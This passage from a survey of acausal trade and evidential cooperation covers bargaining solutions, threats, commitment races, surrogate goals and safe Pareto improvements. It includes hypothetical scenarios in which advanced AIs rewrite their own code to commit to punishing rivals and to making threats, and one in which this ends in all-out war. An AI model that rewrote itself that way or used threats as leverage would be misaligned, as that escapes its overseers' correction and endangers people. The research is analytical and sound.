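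Each agent can usually work on its own part of the sum without knowing what the others are doing. One exception is when some agents only want somebody, somewhere, to prove a particular theorem, since there is no point in everyone proving it. Agents who cannot tell who else is working on it could each decide at random whether to try, as in Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma.

Oesterheld thinks that everyone should use the same impartial weights, though he says he has no general proof of this. His reason is that agents who give their own values extra weight can all end up worse off. Suppose two agents each count their own utility double, and each can either gain 1 for itself or provide 1.5 for the other. Both will keep the 1, though each would have got 1.5 if both had helped.

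Choosing the weights is difficult because different agents' utilities have no common unit. One common method gives each agent's best possible outcome a value of 1 and its worst a value of 0, and weights all agents equally. But a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on these terms would have to devote half of her resources to the beggar's aims and get very little in return, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld prefers weights that make everyone gain equally from the compromise, although measuring these gains also requires comparing utilities. Perhaps agents who contribute more resources should get more.

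The timing of the agreement matters too. In another of his examples, two agents will share a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cakes, but they do not yet know which. Suppose one agent values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, the other has the opposite tastes, and both flavours are equally likely. Each agent will be able to give itself one cake or give the other 1.2 cakes.

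- If each keeps its own cake, each can expect 1.5.
- If each sends its cakes to the other, each can expect 1.8.
- If both send everything to whoever prefers the flavour, that agent gets 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to it, and the other gets nothing. Each can expect 2.2.

The third plan is best before the agents know the flavour. If the machine makes vanilla, however, the strawberry lover gets nothing and would do better to keep a cake. Oesterheld thinks the agents should settle the weights in advance and stick to them, as an updateless agent would. He doubts this problem will often matter in the multiverse, because nobody is likely to learn enough about it to know they are on the losing side.

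Treutlein's *Modeling Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2023) gave a more formal account, treating ECL as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about each other's values and opportunities. He showed that the cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome where no one can gain without someone else losing. He argued against setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities. Instead, the agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains compared with no deal.

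Treutlein also needed a way to define when such an outcome is stable. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium, so he used the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium. Here, each player considers what the others would probably do if it chose each of its possible actions, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but so can outcomes that are worse for everyone.

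The model leaves two important problems open. Some agents might do better by forming a smaller compromise without the others, as Nesov had worried in 2009. It is also unclear what the agents would have done without ECL, which is the baseline for measuring their gains.

### Help without repayment

Drescher had argued that the person you help need not be the person who helps you. Oesterheld extends this to a long line of similar players, each of whom can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the player before them. But a player who gives without knowing their place in the line should expect that the player before them gave too, and so expect to receive $5 for giving up $2.

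This fails if players know their positions in the line. The first player has nobody before them, so they keep the $2. The second player can foresee this and also keeps the money, and each later player does the same for the same reason. The players can avoid this if, before learning their positions, they adopt a policy of giving.

In ECL, you therefore have reason to help beings who could never do anything for you. In *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation*, a LessWrong post about his paper, Oesterheld adds that other civilisations need only reason about the question as you do; they do not have to check whether you helped them. Pretending to cooperate is therefore useless, because if you look for a way to appear generous while giving little, you should expect others to do the same.

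He thinks you can safely leave out only those agents who do not cooperate in this way at all. Every cooperator knows this rule will not exclude it. If you looked for a narrower rule that suited you, other agents would probably look for rules that excluded you.

The correlations can also run in one direction. Suppose that Alice's choice is good evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's, but not the other way round. Nguyen suggests, as Finnveden had in a related argument, that Alice should help Charlie, the person whose choice is evidence about hers. If she does, she has reason to expect that Bob will likewise help the person whose choice is evidence about his, who is Alice.

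### Weak or uneven correlation

The most obvious objection is that hardly any aliens think as we do. Oesterheld accepts that 99.99 percent of agents may not be correlated with us, perhaps because they have never heard of superrationality. But if a billion others are correlated with us, and our cooperation raises each one's chance of cooperating by 1 percentage point, we should expect ten million more cooperators. Agents who benefit without helping anyone do not change this calculation.

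He denies that this is a Pascal's mugging. If each ball in a box has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, you will almost certainly get some blue ones if you draw enough. Likewise, many small and fairly independent chances of cooperation make it almost certain that some cooperation occurs. This reply fails if the chances are not independent. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that everyone in the example is linked to you, and otherwise nobody is, helping still has an expected value of 19, but you will almost certainly lose 1 and gain nothing.

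Some agents could be negatively correlated with you, so that they would be less likely to help if you did. Oesterheld thinks this is rare, because hearing that one stranger cooperates should normally make you expect more cooperation from others. Mathematics also limits how negative correlations can be on average. For example, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing and are positively correlated.

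To state the limit, count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and let *n* be the number of agents. The covariance of two agents' choices measures how much they tend to vary together. The average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4 but cannot be lower than

−1/(4(*n* − 1)).

For 1,001 agents, the lower limit is −1/4,000, so the members of a large group can all agree strongly with one another but cannot all disagree strongly. This limit applies to the average, and you could still be unusual.

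A bigger problem is that your decisions may be much more closely correlated with those of people who share your values than with those of people who do not. In that case, as the example showed, ECL implies that you should serve your own side. Oesterheld argues that the same decision theory can guide agents with very different goals, which is a good reason to expect some correlation between them. But this does not establish how strong that correlation is compared with the correlation among agents who share a goal. Oesterheld acknowledges that cooperators might form clusters based on how strongly they are correlated.

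Experiments on people provide little help. In Prisoner's Dilemma studies that Oesterheld discusses, 97 percent of participants defected when they knew the other player had defected, 84 percent when they knew the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they did not know. The difference would make sense if people treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's unknown choice, but psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality. Oesterheld suspects that most people do not reason superrationally in daily life, so he thinks that those who do are not strongly correlated with the average person.

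Knowledge can also destroy a correlation, as in Drescher's agent-simulates-predictor problem. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker who is nearly always right tells you, before you post your answer to Hofstadter's letter, that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice then provides hardly any further evidence about theirs, so by evidential reasoning you should defect. If all the players hear such forecasts, they all have this reason to defect. Similarly, a distant superintelligence that knew everything about us could not treat its choice as evidence about ours, so it would not have this reason to help us unless it had adopted an updateless policy.

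### Unknown values and different options

Nobody knows what distant agents want, so an attempt to help them may fail. Suppose that in the example each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise produces nothing. If all the agents face the same uncertainty, X can expect to gain 30*q* but still loses 11, so helping is worthwhile only if *q* is above about 37 percent. A much smaller *q* would be enough if help could be three thousand times as valuable as serving oneself, instead of three times.

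Oesterheld replies that we do not know how common our own values are either. Someone from a planet where everyone had the same values might have reason to give little weight to any others. But people on Earth disagree about what matters, so it would be odd to assume that the rest of the universe shares one person's view. This is a good reason not to favour one's own values when estimating what is common, but it is less helpful in deciding what to do for anyone else. Evolution may provide some clues, since beings that evolved under similar pressures might care about similar things.

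To receive help, an agent must also care about what happens in the world, not just about its own actions or state of mind, and this must include places it will never visit. Others must be able to find out what it wants and have some way of providing it. The exchange must also leave everyone better off.

Even agents who know each other's values may have such different options that none of them can tell which of its acts corresponds to another agent's. According to unpublished work that Nguyen mentions, this problem is serious enough to make ECL irrelevant. Nguyen answers that the agents could all make the same abstract commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with, and each could carry it out according to its circumstances.

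This makes the correlation more plausible, because very different beings might consider the same general question. But each agent that makes the commitment must still work out whose values to include and how to weigh them. If the agents reach very different answers, many of them may gain little from each other.

### Infinite populations and cluelessness

An infinite universe might contain infinitely many agents who choose as you do. In ordinary arithmetic, infinitely many gains of $1 add up to the same infinite total as infinitely many gains of $2, so it seems not to matter which they choose. This is a problem for ECL, which relies on there being many such agents.

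Nguyen and Oesterheld point out that infinite universes cause trouble for almost any ethical view that adds up value. Under several proposed solutions, the $2 is still the better choice. One compares the totals in a region as the region grows. Another gives different places different weights, as UDASSA does with observers, so that the total stays finite. Oesterheld expects most conclusions about finite worlds to hold under whatever solution turns out to be right.

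If the universe has infinitely many copies of the two million agents and we compare growing regions of it, the loss from your own act becomes negligible. X then gains if *b* is more than a third of *a*, the same condition as when both numbers were very large. An infinite population therefore does not remove the worry that people who share your values may be much more closely correlated with you than others are.

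The cluelessness objection is that your choice may also be evidence of things you have not thought of, some of which might be bad enough to outweigh the benefits of cooperation. Nguyen replies that you face this problem whether or not you cooperate. If your choices are evidence about distant agents, then so is a decision to ignore ECL and improve the lives of farm animals instead.

That is true, but it widens the problem without solving it. In one commenter's example, you think there is a 10 percent chance that acausal effects are real. If they are, the value of some act could be anywhere from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51. If they are not, its value is 10^20. The act's expected value is then between about −5 × 10^49 and 10^50, so you do not know whether it is positive.

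Another response is to act as if acausal effects did not exist, because then at least you would know what to do. Nguyen is uncomfortable with this, since the same principle would require people to ignore many other possibilities just because they are confusing.

### What to do about it

Oesterheld does not think ECL should change much about how people treat each other on Earth. There are relatively few people here, and they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices can provide. They can also reward and punish each other, so ordinary cooperation already works well.

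He suggests that people who want to benefit distant value systems give up things that matter little to them but a lot to others, and avoid contests in which the two sides' efforts cancel out. He quotes Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control could each give the same amount to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. The balance between the two campaigns would stay roughly the same, and more people would get help.

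He also recommends promoting cooperation, moral reflection and respect for a wide range of values. His most important recommendation is ensuring that future superintelligent AIs reason well about decision theory. Such AIs could learn far more than we can about what other civilisations want, and could stop spending resources on them if they turned out not to exist. If people instead gave an AI the compromise values directly, any mistake in the argument for ECL would become part of its goals.

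Oesterheld argues that an AI's original goals still matter even though it would end up serving the compromise, because they affect what the compromise is. If *m* equally powerful civilisations each build an AI that joins the compromise, each civilisation has a 1/*m* share of influence over all *m* AIs, which adds up to as much influence as full control over one AI. People who care about human values therefore still have reason to build AIs that share them.

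Lukas Finnveden reached similar practical conclusions in 2023. He estimated that ECL makes work on AIs that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, though this does not show how valuable the work would be without ECL. Nguyen also recommends trying to make powerful AIs cooperate in this way, even if they do not share human values. The work may be urgent if an AI's first views on decision theory turn out to be permanent, but it could also divert effort from alignment.

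Other estimates are equally rough. Oesterheld thought acting on ECL would help his values as much as multiplying his resources, and those of like-minded agents correlated with him, by 1.5 to 5. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that knowing all the answers about ECL would be 5 to 10 percent as valuable as knowing all the answers about alignment. He later thought some of the numbers behind this guess were too low.

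None of these figures comes from a measurement of how closely different agents' choices are correlated, and they would be very different if people who share our values were several times as correlated with us as everyone else is. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject lists several pieces from 2023 on this sort of uneven correlation, including one on whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs. The group, whose predecessor supported some of the early research, says ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

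## Bargaining, threats and commitment without contact, 2017 to 2026

Two isolated agents may each be sure that the other is willing to trade and still fail to trade, because many deals would benefit both and each agent must work out alone which one to carry out. Treutlein suggested that the parties to ECL might settle on the Nash bargaining solution. But there are also good arguments for other solutions, and two agents who choose different ones can both end up with nothing.

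### Two fair deals that conflict

In a hypothetical bargain, two agents each get 0 if they make no deal. Their best possible deals lie on a frontier made of two straight lines, from (0, 10) to (8, 6) and from (8, 6) to (10, 0), where the first number in each pair is what the first agent gets.

The mathematician John Nash proposed his solution in 1950. It picks the deal with the largest product of gains, which here is (8, 6), with a product of 48. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another in 1975. It finds the most each agent could get from any deal the other would accept, then gives both agents the same fraction of their own maximum. Here both maximums are 10, so the agents should get equal amounts. The highest equal amount on the frontier is 20/3, or about 6.67 each.

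The two rules differ in how they respond when the set of possible deals changes. Under Nash's rule, removing deals that the agents would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an agent never ends up worse off when new deals raise the most it could get for each amount the other agent might receive. Both principles sound reasonable, so an agent thinking alone has no obvious way to tell which one its partner will find more convincing.

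If the first agent expects the Nash solution and the second expects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first will demand 8 and the second 6.67. They cannot both get what they demand, because a deal that gives the first agent 8 leaves only 6 for the second. Each could do its part in the deal it considers fair, and both might still gain something. But an agent that helps on any terms gives its partners a reason to offer very little, so it may decide to help only those who meet its demand. If both agents decide this, neither helps the other and both get 0.

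Threats can also change the terms. Suppose that, if there is no deal, the first agent will do something in its own region that the second hates, so that the second gets −20 instead of 0. Both solutions move to about (8.33, 5), so the first agent gains from being able to do harm even if it never does any.

### Armstrong's trading network

In a series of posts from May and June 2017, Armstrong set aside the question of how agents choose terms and examined what else could limit acausal trade. He assumed that a fair deal gives both sides the same benefit, as each measures it. In his setup, the agents are in separate rooms and will never meet. Each may or may not exist, and each can give up some of its own utility to raise another's.

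In his main example, the more an agent has helped its partner, the more of its own utility it gives up for each further unit of help. Once it has raised its partner's utility by *x*, further help lowers its own utility at a rate of *x* per unit, so it has given up *x*²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist, each should raise the other's utility by 1. Each then gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

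Now let *q* be the probability that the other agent exists. Each agent should stop helping when the cost of further help reaches *q*, so it gives *q* units at a cost of *q*²/2. It can expect *q* × *q* in return, which leaves a gain of

*q*² − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

If *q* is one half, the gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was under certainty. If *q* is a tenth, the gain is 0.005, a hundredth of what it was. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". When *q* is lower, the partner is less likely to exist, and if it does exist, it will give less because it has the same doubts about you.

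The squaring arises because each further unit of help requires a larger sacrifice than the last. In Fox's example of time and space, every unit requires the same sacrifice, so the gain falls linearly with doubt until trade is no longer worthwhile. The gain also grows with the number of traders. If *n* + 1 agents all certainly exist, each gains *n*/2, or more if one act can help several partners at once. In that case, losing a few members reduces the network's gains more than proportionally.

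Armstrong also considered unusual agents. Distant agents know only what is typical, so they will not set aside much for an agent with rare values, and that agent has less reason to help them. In his example, all humans share the same values and choose one person to decide what humanity does. By coincidence, that person's way of making decisions is unconnected to everyone else's. The person can refuse to trade without changing how distant agents treat humanity, since those agents could not have foreseen the coincidence. Humanity cannot exploit this by deliberately choosing such a person, because distant agents could predict that policy.

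Armstrong concluded that most of the difficulties were practical, though he had expected to find subtle theoretical problems. Traders may have incompatible goals or different ideas of fairness, and some developers may deliberately build AIs that don't trade. He thought a lot of trade might happen anyway if the number of possible partners was enormous. But he warned that traders have to imagine all their partners and could easily imagine them wrongly.

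*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post, makes this last point more harshly. It argues that neither agent has a description of the other to start from, though accounts of acausal trade usually describe two agents who can model each other in detail. Each can know only what follows from its general picture of the universe, and there are more possible agents to consider than atoms in the visible universe.

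One forum commenter described partners who would escape this objection. Factions on Earth cannot agree on what to do with space, so they send out probes with different goals. The expansion of the universe eventually carries the probes out of contact. Each probe knows how people designed the others and can still see old light from the regions the others were heading for. Some probes may work out that each could achieve more of its goals in the other's region, and so serve each other's goals. This looks like the most practical kind of acausal trade, but the factions could also have agreed on terms before the launch, in which case the probes would only be carrying out an ordinary agreement that nobody could enforce any longer.

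### Insurance against never existing

Armstrong's model leaves out one kind of deal. An agent could ignore its own existence and ask what all possible agents would have agreed to before any of them knew who would exist. Agents that accepted this reasoning would all pursue one joint goal, a weighted combination of all the values that agents might have had. Dai reached a similar conclusion in 2009.

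Armstrong argues that no existing agent has anything to gain from such a deal. Anyone who foresees Newcomb's problem or counterfactual mugging has a selfish reason to become someone who takes one box or pays Omega, but nobody can prepare for anything before they exist. If Omega tells you that there was a 50 percent chance that someone with completely different values would have been born instead of you, you gain nothing by promoting those values now, and you never could have gained anything by it.

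He allows some exceptions. If many agents had accepted the joint goal and would punish any who did not, accepting it could benefit an agent. If every possible world exists and you care about all of them, the people you might have been are real and can help you in return, but helping them would then be ordinary acausal trade.

This argument will not persuade a committed updateless agent, which does not ask whether a policy benefits it now that it exists. But it shows that an agent that is not already updateless has no reason to become so. Whether an AI accepts deals that predate it would then depend on its makers, who exist before it does. Armstrong thinks they have no obligation to build an AI that accepts such deals.

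### Commitment races

Even agents who certainly exist and want to trade may do badly if they decide on their terms too soon. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents who care only about the consequences of their choices and not about how their situation came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they will give in to a credible threat, however unfair. The agent that commits first can therefore control what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver benefits from being the first to throw away the steering wheel.

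An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of clock time. Two agents in different universes can therefore be in a race. Each knows that the other is trying to predict it and will adapt to the prediction, so each wants to settle its own policy before thinking much about the other.

In the bargaining example, suppose that if neither agent commits itself, they settle halfway between the two solutions, at about (7.33, 6.33). An agent that waits accepts the other's commitment, but if both commit themselves, there is no deal. Let *r* be the chance that the second agent commits itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The first agent can then expect

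- 8(1 − *r*) if it commits itself to getting 8, and
- 7.33(1 − *r*) + 6.67*r* if it waits.

Committing is better only if *r* is below about 9 percent. Agents have much more reason to race if they expect each other to make greedier commitments. If each agent might commit to getting 9.5, an agent that waits and gives in will get very little. The first agent would get 9.5(1 − *r*) by committing and 7.33(1 − *r*) + *r* by waiting, so it should commit unless *r* is above about 68 percent.

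In Kokotajlo's own example of a disaster, two advanced AIs each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and severely punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as the limit. When they learn about each other years later, each considers the other a bully, and neither can back down from all-out war.

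To the objection that an AI clever enough to do this would also be clever enough to see the danger, Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes agents to commit before they have thought enough. They would be better off as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by not waiting. Another objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could commit just by changing its code, and that it might also be harder to retaliate against or care less about its reputation.

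Updateless decision theory does not clearly solve the problem. An updateless agent carries out the policy that looked best given its original beliefs. If it believed that most others would give in, it may have adopted a greedy policy, which it will keep even when it meets someone equally stubborn. An agent that learns about its partner before choosing a policy avoids this mistake, but its choice may no longer be linked to its partner's, as in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to find a good solution. Kokotajlo later wrote that he was less sure one existed, even in theory.

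Another LessWrong writer proposed a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. At the end of the delay, each party could confirm or withdraw its commitment, depending on what the others did. This might help AIs in the same world, but isolated agents have no shared procedure that could impose a delay.

### Making threats less profitable

Yudkowsky had suggested that an agent whose partner has a slightly different idea of fairness should sometimes accept a deal it considers unfair, but just rarely enough that the partner gains nothing by demanding it. In the example, the first agent demands 8, but the second thinks 6.67 is fair for the first. The second should therefore accept with a probability just below 6.67/8, or five-sixths. The first then expects slightly less than 6.67, while the second still expects almost 5 instead of the 0 it would get by refusing.

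Others who expect this policy have a reason to ask for less. The policy is less useful against an agent that committed earlier because it expected more compliant partners. Anthony DiGiovanni and his colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk have studied bargaining between agents with such mistaken expectations.

In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022), Diffractor looked for a bargaining solution that gives agents less to gain from threats. The post and its sequel begin with games in which the players can pay each other. One established solution to these games, the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, assumes that without an agreement each player would try to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The players then split equally what they gain by cooperating instead.

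Suppose that Bob has three options and that Alice can only pay him.

| Bob's choice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Help Alice** | 10 | 2 |
| **Please himself** | 2 | 4 |
| **Harm Alice** | −20 | 0 |

Helping Alice produces the largest total, 12. In a fight, Bob would choose to harm her, so the players gain 32 by avoiding the fight, or 16 each. Alice therefore gives Bob 14, which leaves him with 16 and her with −4. If Bob could do twice as much harm, he would end up with 26 and Alice with −14.

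Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, short for "Random-Order Surplus Extraction". Under it, Alice only has to pay Bob enough to make helping her as good for him as pleasing himself. She pays 2, which leaves her with 8 and Bob with 4. Bob's ability to harm her makes no difference because he would not harm her for its own sake.

When both players have several options, the ROSE value averages two versions of the game, with a different player holding the "initiative" in each. The player with the initiative assumes that the other will do whatever is best for itself, and gives it the minimum needed to get its help. The other player then claims any gains that remain. With more players, the value is an average over every possible order of the players.

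A commenter asked how an honest baker could survive under this rule. Once Bob has baked a loaf, he has no use for it, so Alice need only pay him a cent. The commenter answered that Bob could phone her before baking and agree on a price that covered his ingredients. An isolated agent has the same problem but can't contact its partner. It may have to spend resources before its partner does anything, and it can rely only on what the two would have agreed.

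A version of the ROSE value also works when agents cannot pay each other, as in the example with the two straight lines. A possible deal is a ROSE point if some line touches the frontier there without crossing it, and the deal is halfway between the points where that line reaches the first agent's maximum of 10 and the second agent's maximum. Reducing the second agent's no-deal payoff to −20 changes neither maximum, so the threat gains the first agent nothing.

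However, there are three ROSE points: (5, 7.5), (8, 6) and about (8.33, 5). The first agent prefers the third point and the second agent prefers the first, so they again have to choose a deal without talking. Diffractor suggested that they bargain over which point to choose, and repeat the process until only a tiny amount is in dispute. A reader asked what would stop a stubborn player from making threats at each new stage.

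The solution also does not protect against every kind of threat. An agent can still profit by worsening all of its partner's options except the ones it wants the partner to choose. Its profit then depends on how much it gains when the partner gives in, not on how much harm it could do. This improves on the CoCo value, but the solution assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and accepts the same rule. Diffractor had no argument from simpler assumptions that agents would accept the rule.

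### Reducing the cost of disagreement

Other researchers have tried to make failed bargaining less harmful without deciding who should get what. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

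An agent with a surrogate goal cares about protecting something worthless as well as what it really values. Suppose that it values a forest and adopts the goal of protecting a particular vase. It treats a threat to smash the vase exactly as it would treat a threat to burn the forest. A threatener can then target the vase with equal success, and if the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, only a vase is lost. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to make agents built on language models behave this way. According to the paper, a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, unlike a commitment never to give in. But the threatener must believe that the surrogate goal is genuine. A threatener with no contact with the agent would also have to guess that the vase was the thing to threaten, much as Bostrom's aliens have to guess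 the recipe for a cookie.

In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea as "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it. The argument relies on the assumptions that players never choose a strictly dominated action and that they play games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

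Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken. The second player has a third option, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so it would never concede in the original game. The players agree to choose "dare" or "swerve" on paper first, and to let the result determine what they actually do and who pays whom.

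| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **First dares, second swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **First swerves, second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first pays it 3, which turns payoffs of 8 and 0 into 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they use a random device that makes them crash only five times in twelve and swerve otherwise. Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so each player's incentives are unchanged. The players may disagree about who would have swerved, but both can see that no outcome is worse for either of them.

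Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested such schemes on randomly generated games and found that improvements were much more common with payments. Isolated agents can neither pay each other nor watch a random device together. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), deals with commitments that players can check only afterwards, but isolated agents cannot check each other's commitments even then.

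Agents need less contact if they can read or accurately predict each other's programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants choosing a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both sides get nothing. Each may insist on its favourite because it expects the other to give way.

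To avoid this, each side can submit a program that works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it plays its original strategy.
2. It works out what would happen if both played their original strategies.
3. It looks up what it would accept instead of that outcome.
4. If the other program would accept the same replacement, it carries out its part. Otherwise it does what it would originally have done.

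Both assistants can still insist on their favourite slots, but if they clash, they meet in the third slot and get 1 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player will want to use a program like this if the player is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Under similar assumptions, each player is guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. A player that falls back on this payoff loses no bargaining power, because its rival could not have pushed it lower in an efficient deal.

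In the example with the two straight lines, however, each agent's lowest payoff on the frontier is 0. The guarantee would prevent a war that left both agents at −50, but it would not get them any of the gains from trade. The guarantee also assumes that the players can read each other's code exactly. Two isolated agents would have to guess both each other's code and which replacement the other would accept.

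Agents may also make greedier demands once disagreement does them less harm, much as insured people may take more risks. Their partners would then have a reason to reject the scheme. This was one of the open problems in a research agenda published in April after a February workshop, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). The agenda also considers two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Promising to back down if their demands clash might not help, because a rival that saw the promise could safely demand more.

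A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs would not work this out themselves. The reply was that they probably would, but that they or their makers might first make a commitment that ruled out the better options. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes plans to test whether current models make this kind of mistake.

### Critch's theorem and acausal normalcy

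Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, thinks that negotiating with one partner at a time is the wrong approach to acausal trade. His view grew out of his work on cooperation by Löb's theorem. In 2019 he published a version of the theorem for agents that can search only for proofs up to a certain length, *k*. Suppose one can prove that a statement about such agents, such as that two of them will cooperate, would be true if it had a sufficiently short proof. The statement is then provable whenever *k* is large enough. The limit on proof length does not prevent this, because a proof can specify a huge *k* by its digits, which take up very little space.

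Critch also recommends a simpler result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. Each member follows the rule of cooperating if it can prove "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true". The members can then reason as follows:

1. If *x* is true, then "if *x* is provable, then *x* is true" is true as well.
2. So if *x* is provable, that longer sentence is provable too.
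3. By the rule, a proof of the longer sentence makes everyone cooperate. So if *x* is provable, *x* is true.
4. Step 3 has just proved the longer sentence.
5. By the rule, everyone cooperates.

This proof avoids the endless loop of mutual simulation, but each member must know that the others follow the rule. Like the proofs about FairBot, the lemma gives isolated agents no way to find out whether the others do.

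In a 2023 post on "acausal normalcy", Critch argued that civilisations should use this kind of reasoning to find norms that nearly everyone could accept. Producing something that many others value is more efficient than arranging separate deals, because they can all reward it at once. Civilisations can also influence what others come to value or tolerate, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch thought moral philosophy was already a rough attempt to find such norms, since moral philosophers try to work out what beings who reflect on how to behave should conclude.

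Critch's main candidate for a shared norm is respect for boundaries, such as skin, the fence around a garden or the border of a country. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks this norm is more likely to be widespread than, say, a norm of following each season's fashions, because living things need boundaries to exist. It would require aliens to ask before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations to get our agreement before filling our region with copies of themselves.

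Critch wanted to reassure people frightened by stories like Roko's. He thought it was a mistake to concentrate on the worst possible partners, and that species were unlikely to agree on rules against their own existence. But he did not expect AIs to discover and obey these norms automatically, or think the norms would save humanity from a dangerous AI.

One commenter asked how this differed from ECL, which also works without simulations. The commenter thought that both are limited to partners whose choices are already linked to ours, and that simulating someone is meant to create a link where none existed. Critch's proofs do not create such a link with a stranger who has never considered the same rule.

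Another reader expected the norms to favour the powerful. A weak civilisation would gladly accept norms that stop others from crushing it, but the stronger a civilisation is, the less it needs them. Uncertainty about whether someone stronger exists might restrain a strong civilisation, though there is no reason to think that this would exactly cancel its advantage. The reader also wondered whether our ancestors should have a say, since they had great power over whether we would exist. If they valued monogamy only because it limited disease, we could drop it now that there are other ways to limit disease, but if they valued it for its own sake, we might owe them some respect for it.

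Another difficulty is that Payor's lemma works for any *x*. If every member of a group would punish strangers on finding the corresponding proof, the same five steps prove that they will punish strangers. The lemma shows how a norm can support itself once agents have adopted the right rule, but a separate argument is needed for why the norm should be respect for boundaries. Critch only sketched that argument and left the full version for another time.

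Respect for boundaries could still help with bargaining, because it suggests a natural no-deal point, at which everyone leaves everyone else alone. An agent that lowered its partner's payoff to −20 would break the norm, and others could ignore the threat when working out fair terms. But (8, 6) and (6.67, 6.67) both respect the two agents' boundaries, so the agents would need a much more specific norm to choose between these payoffs.
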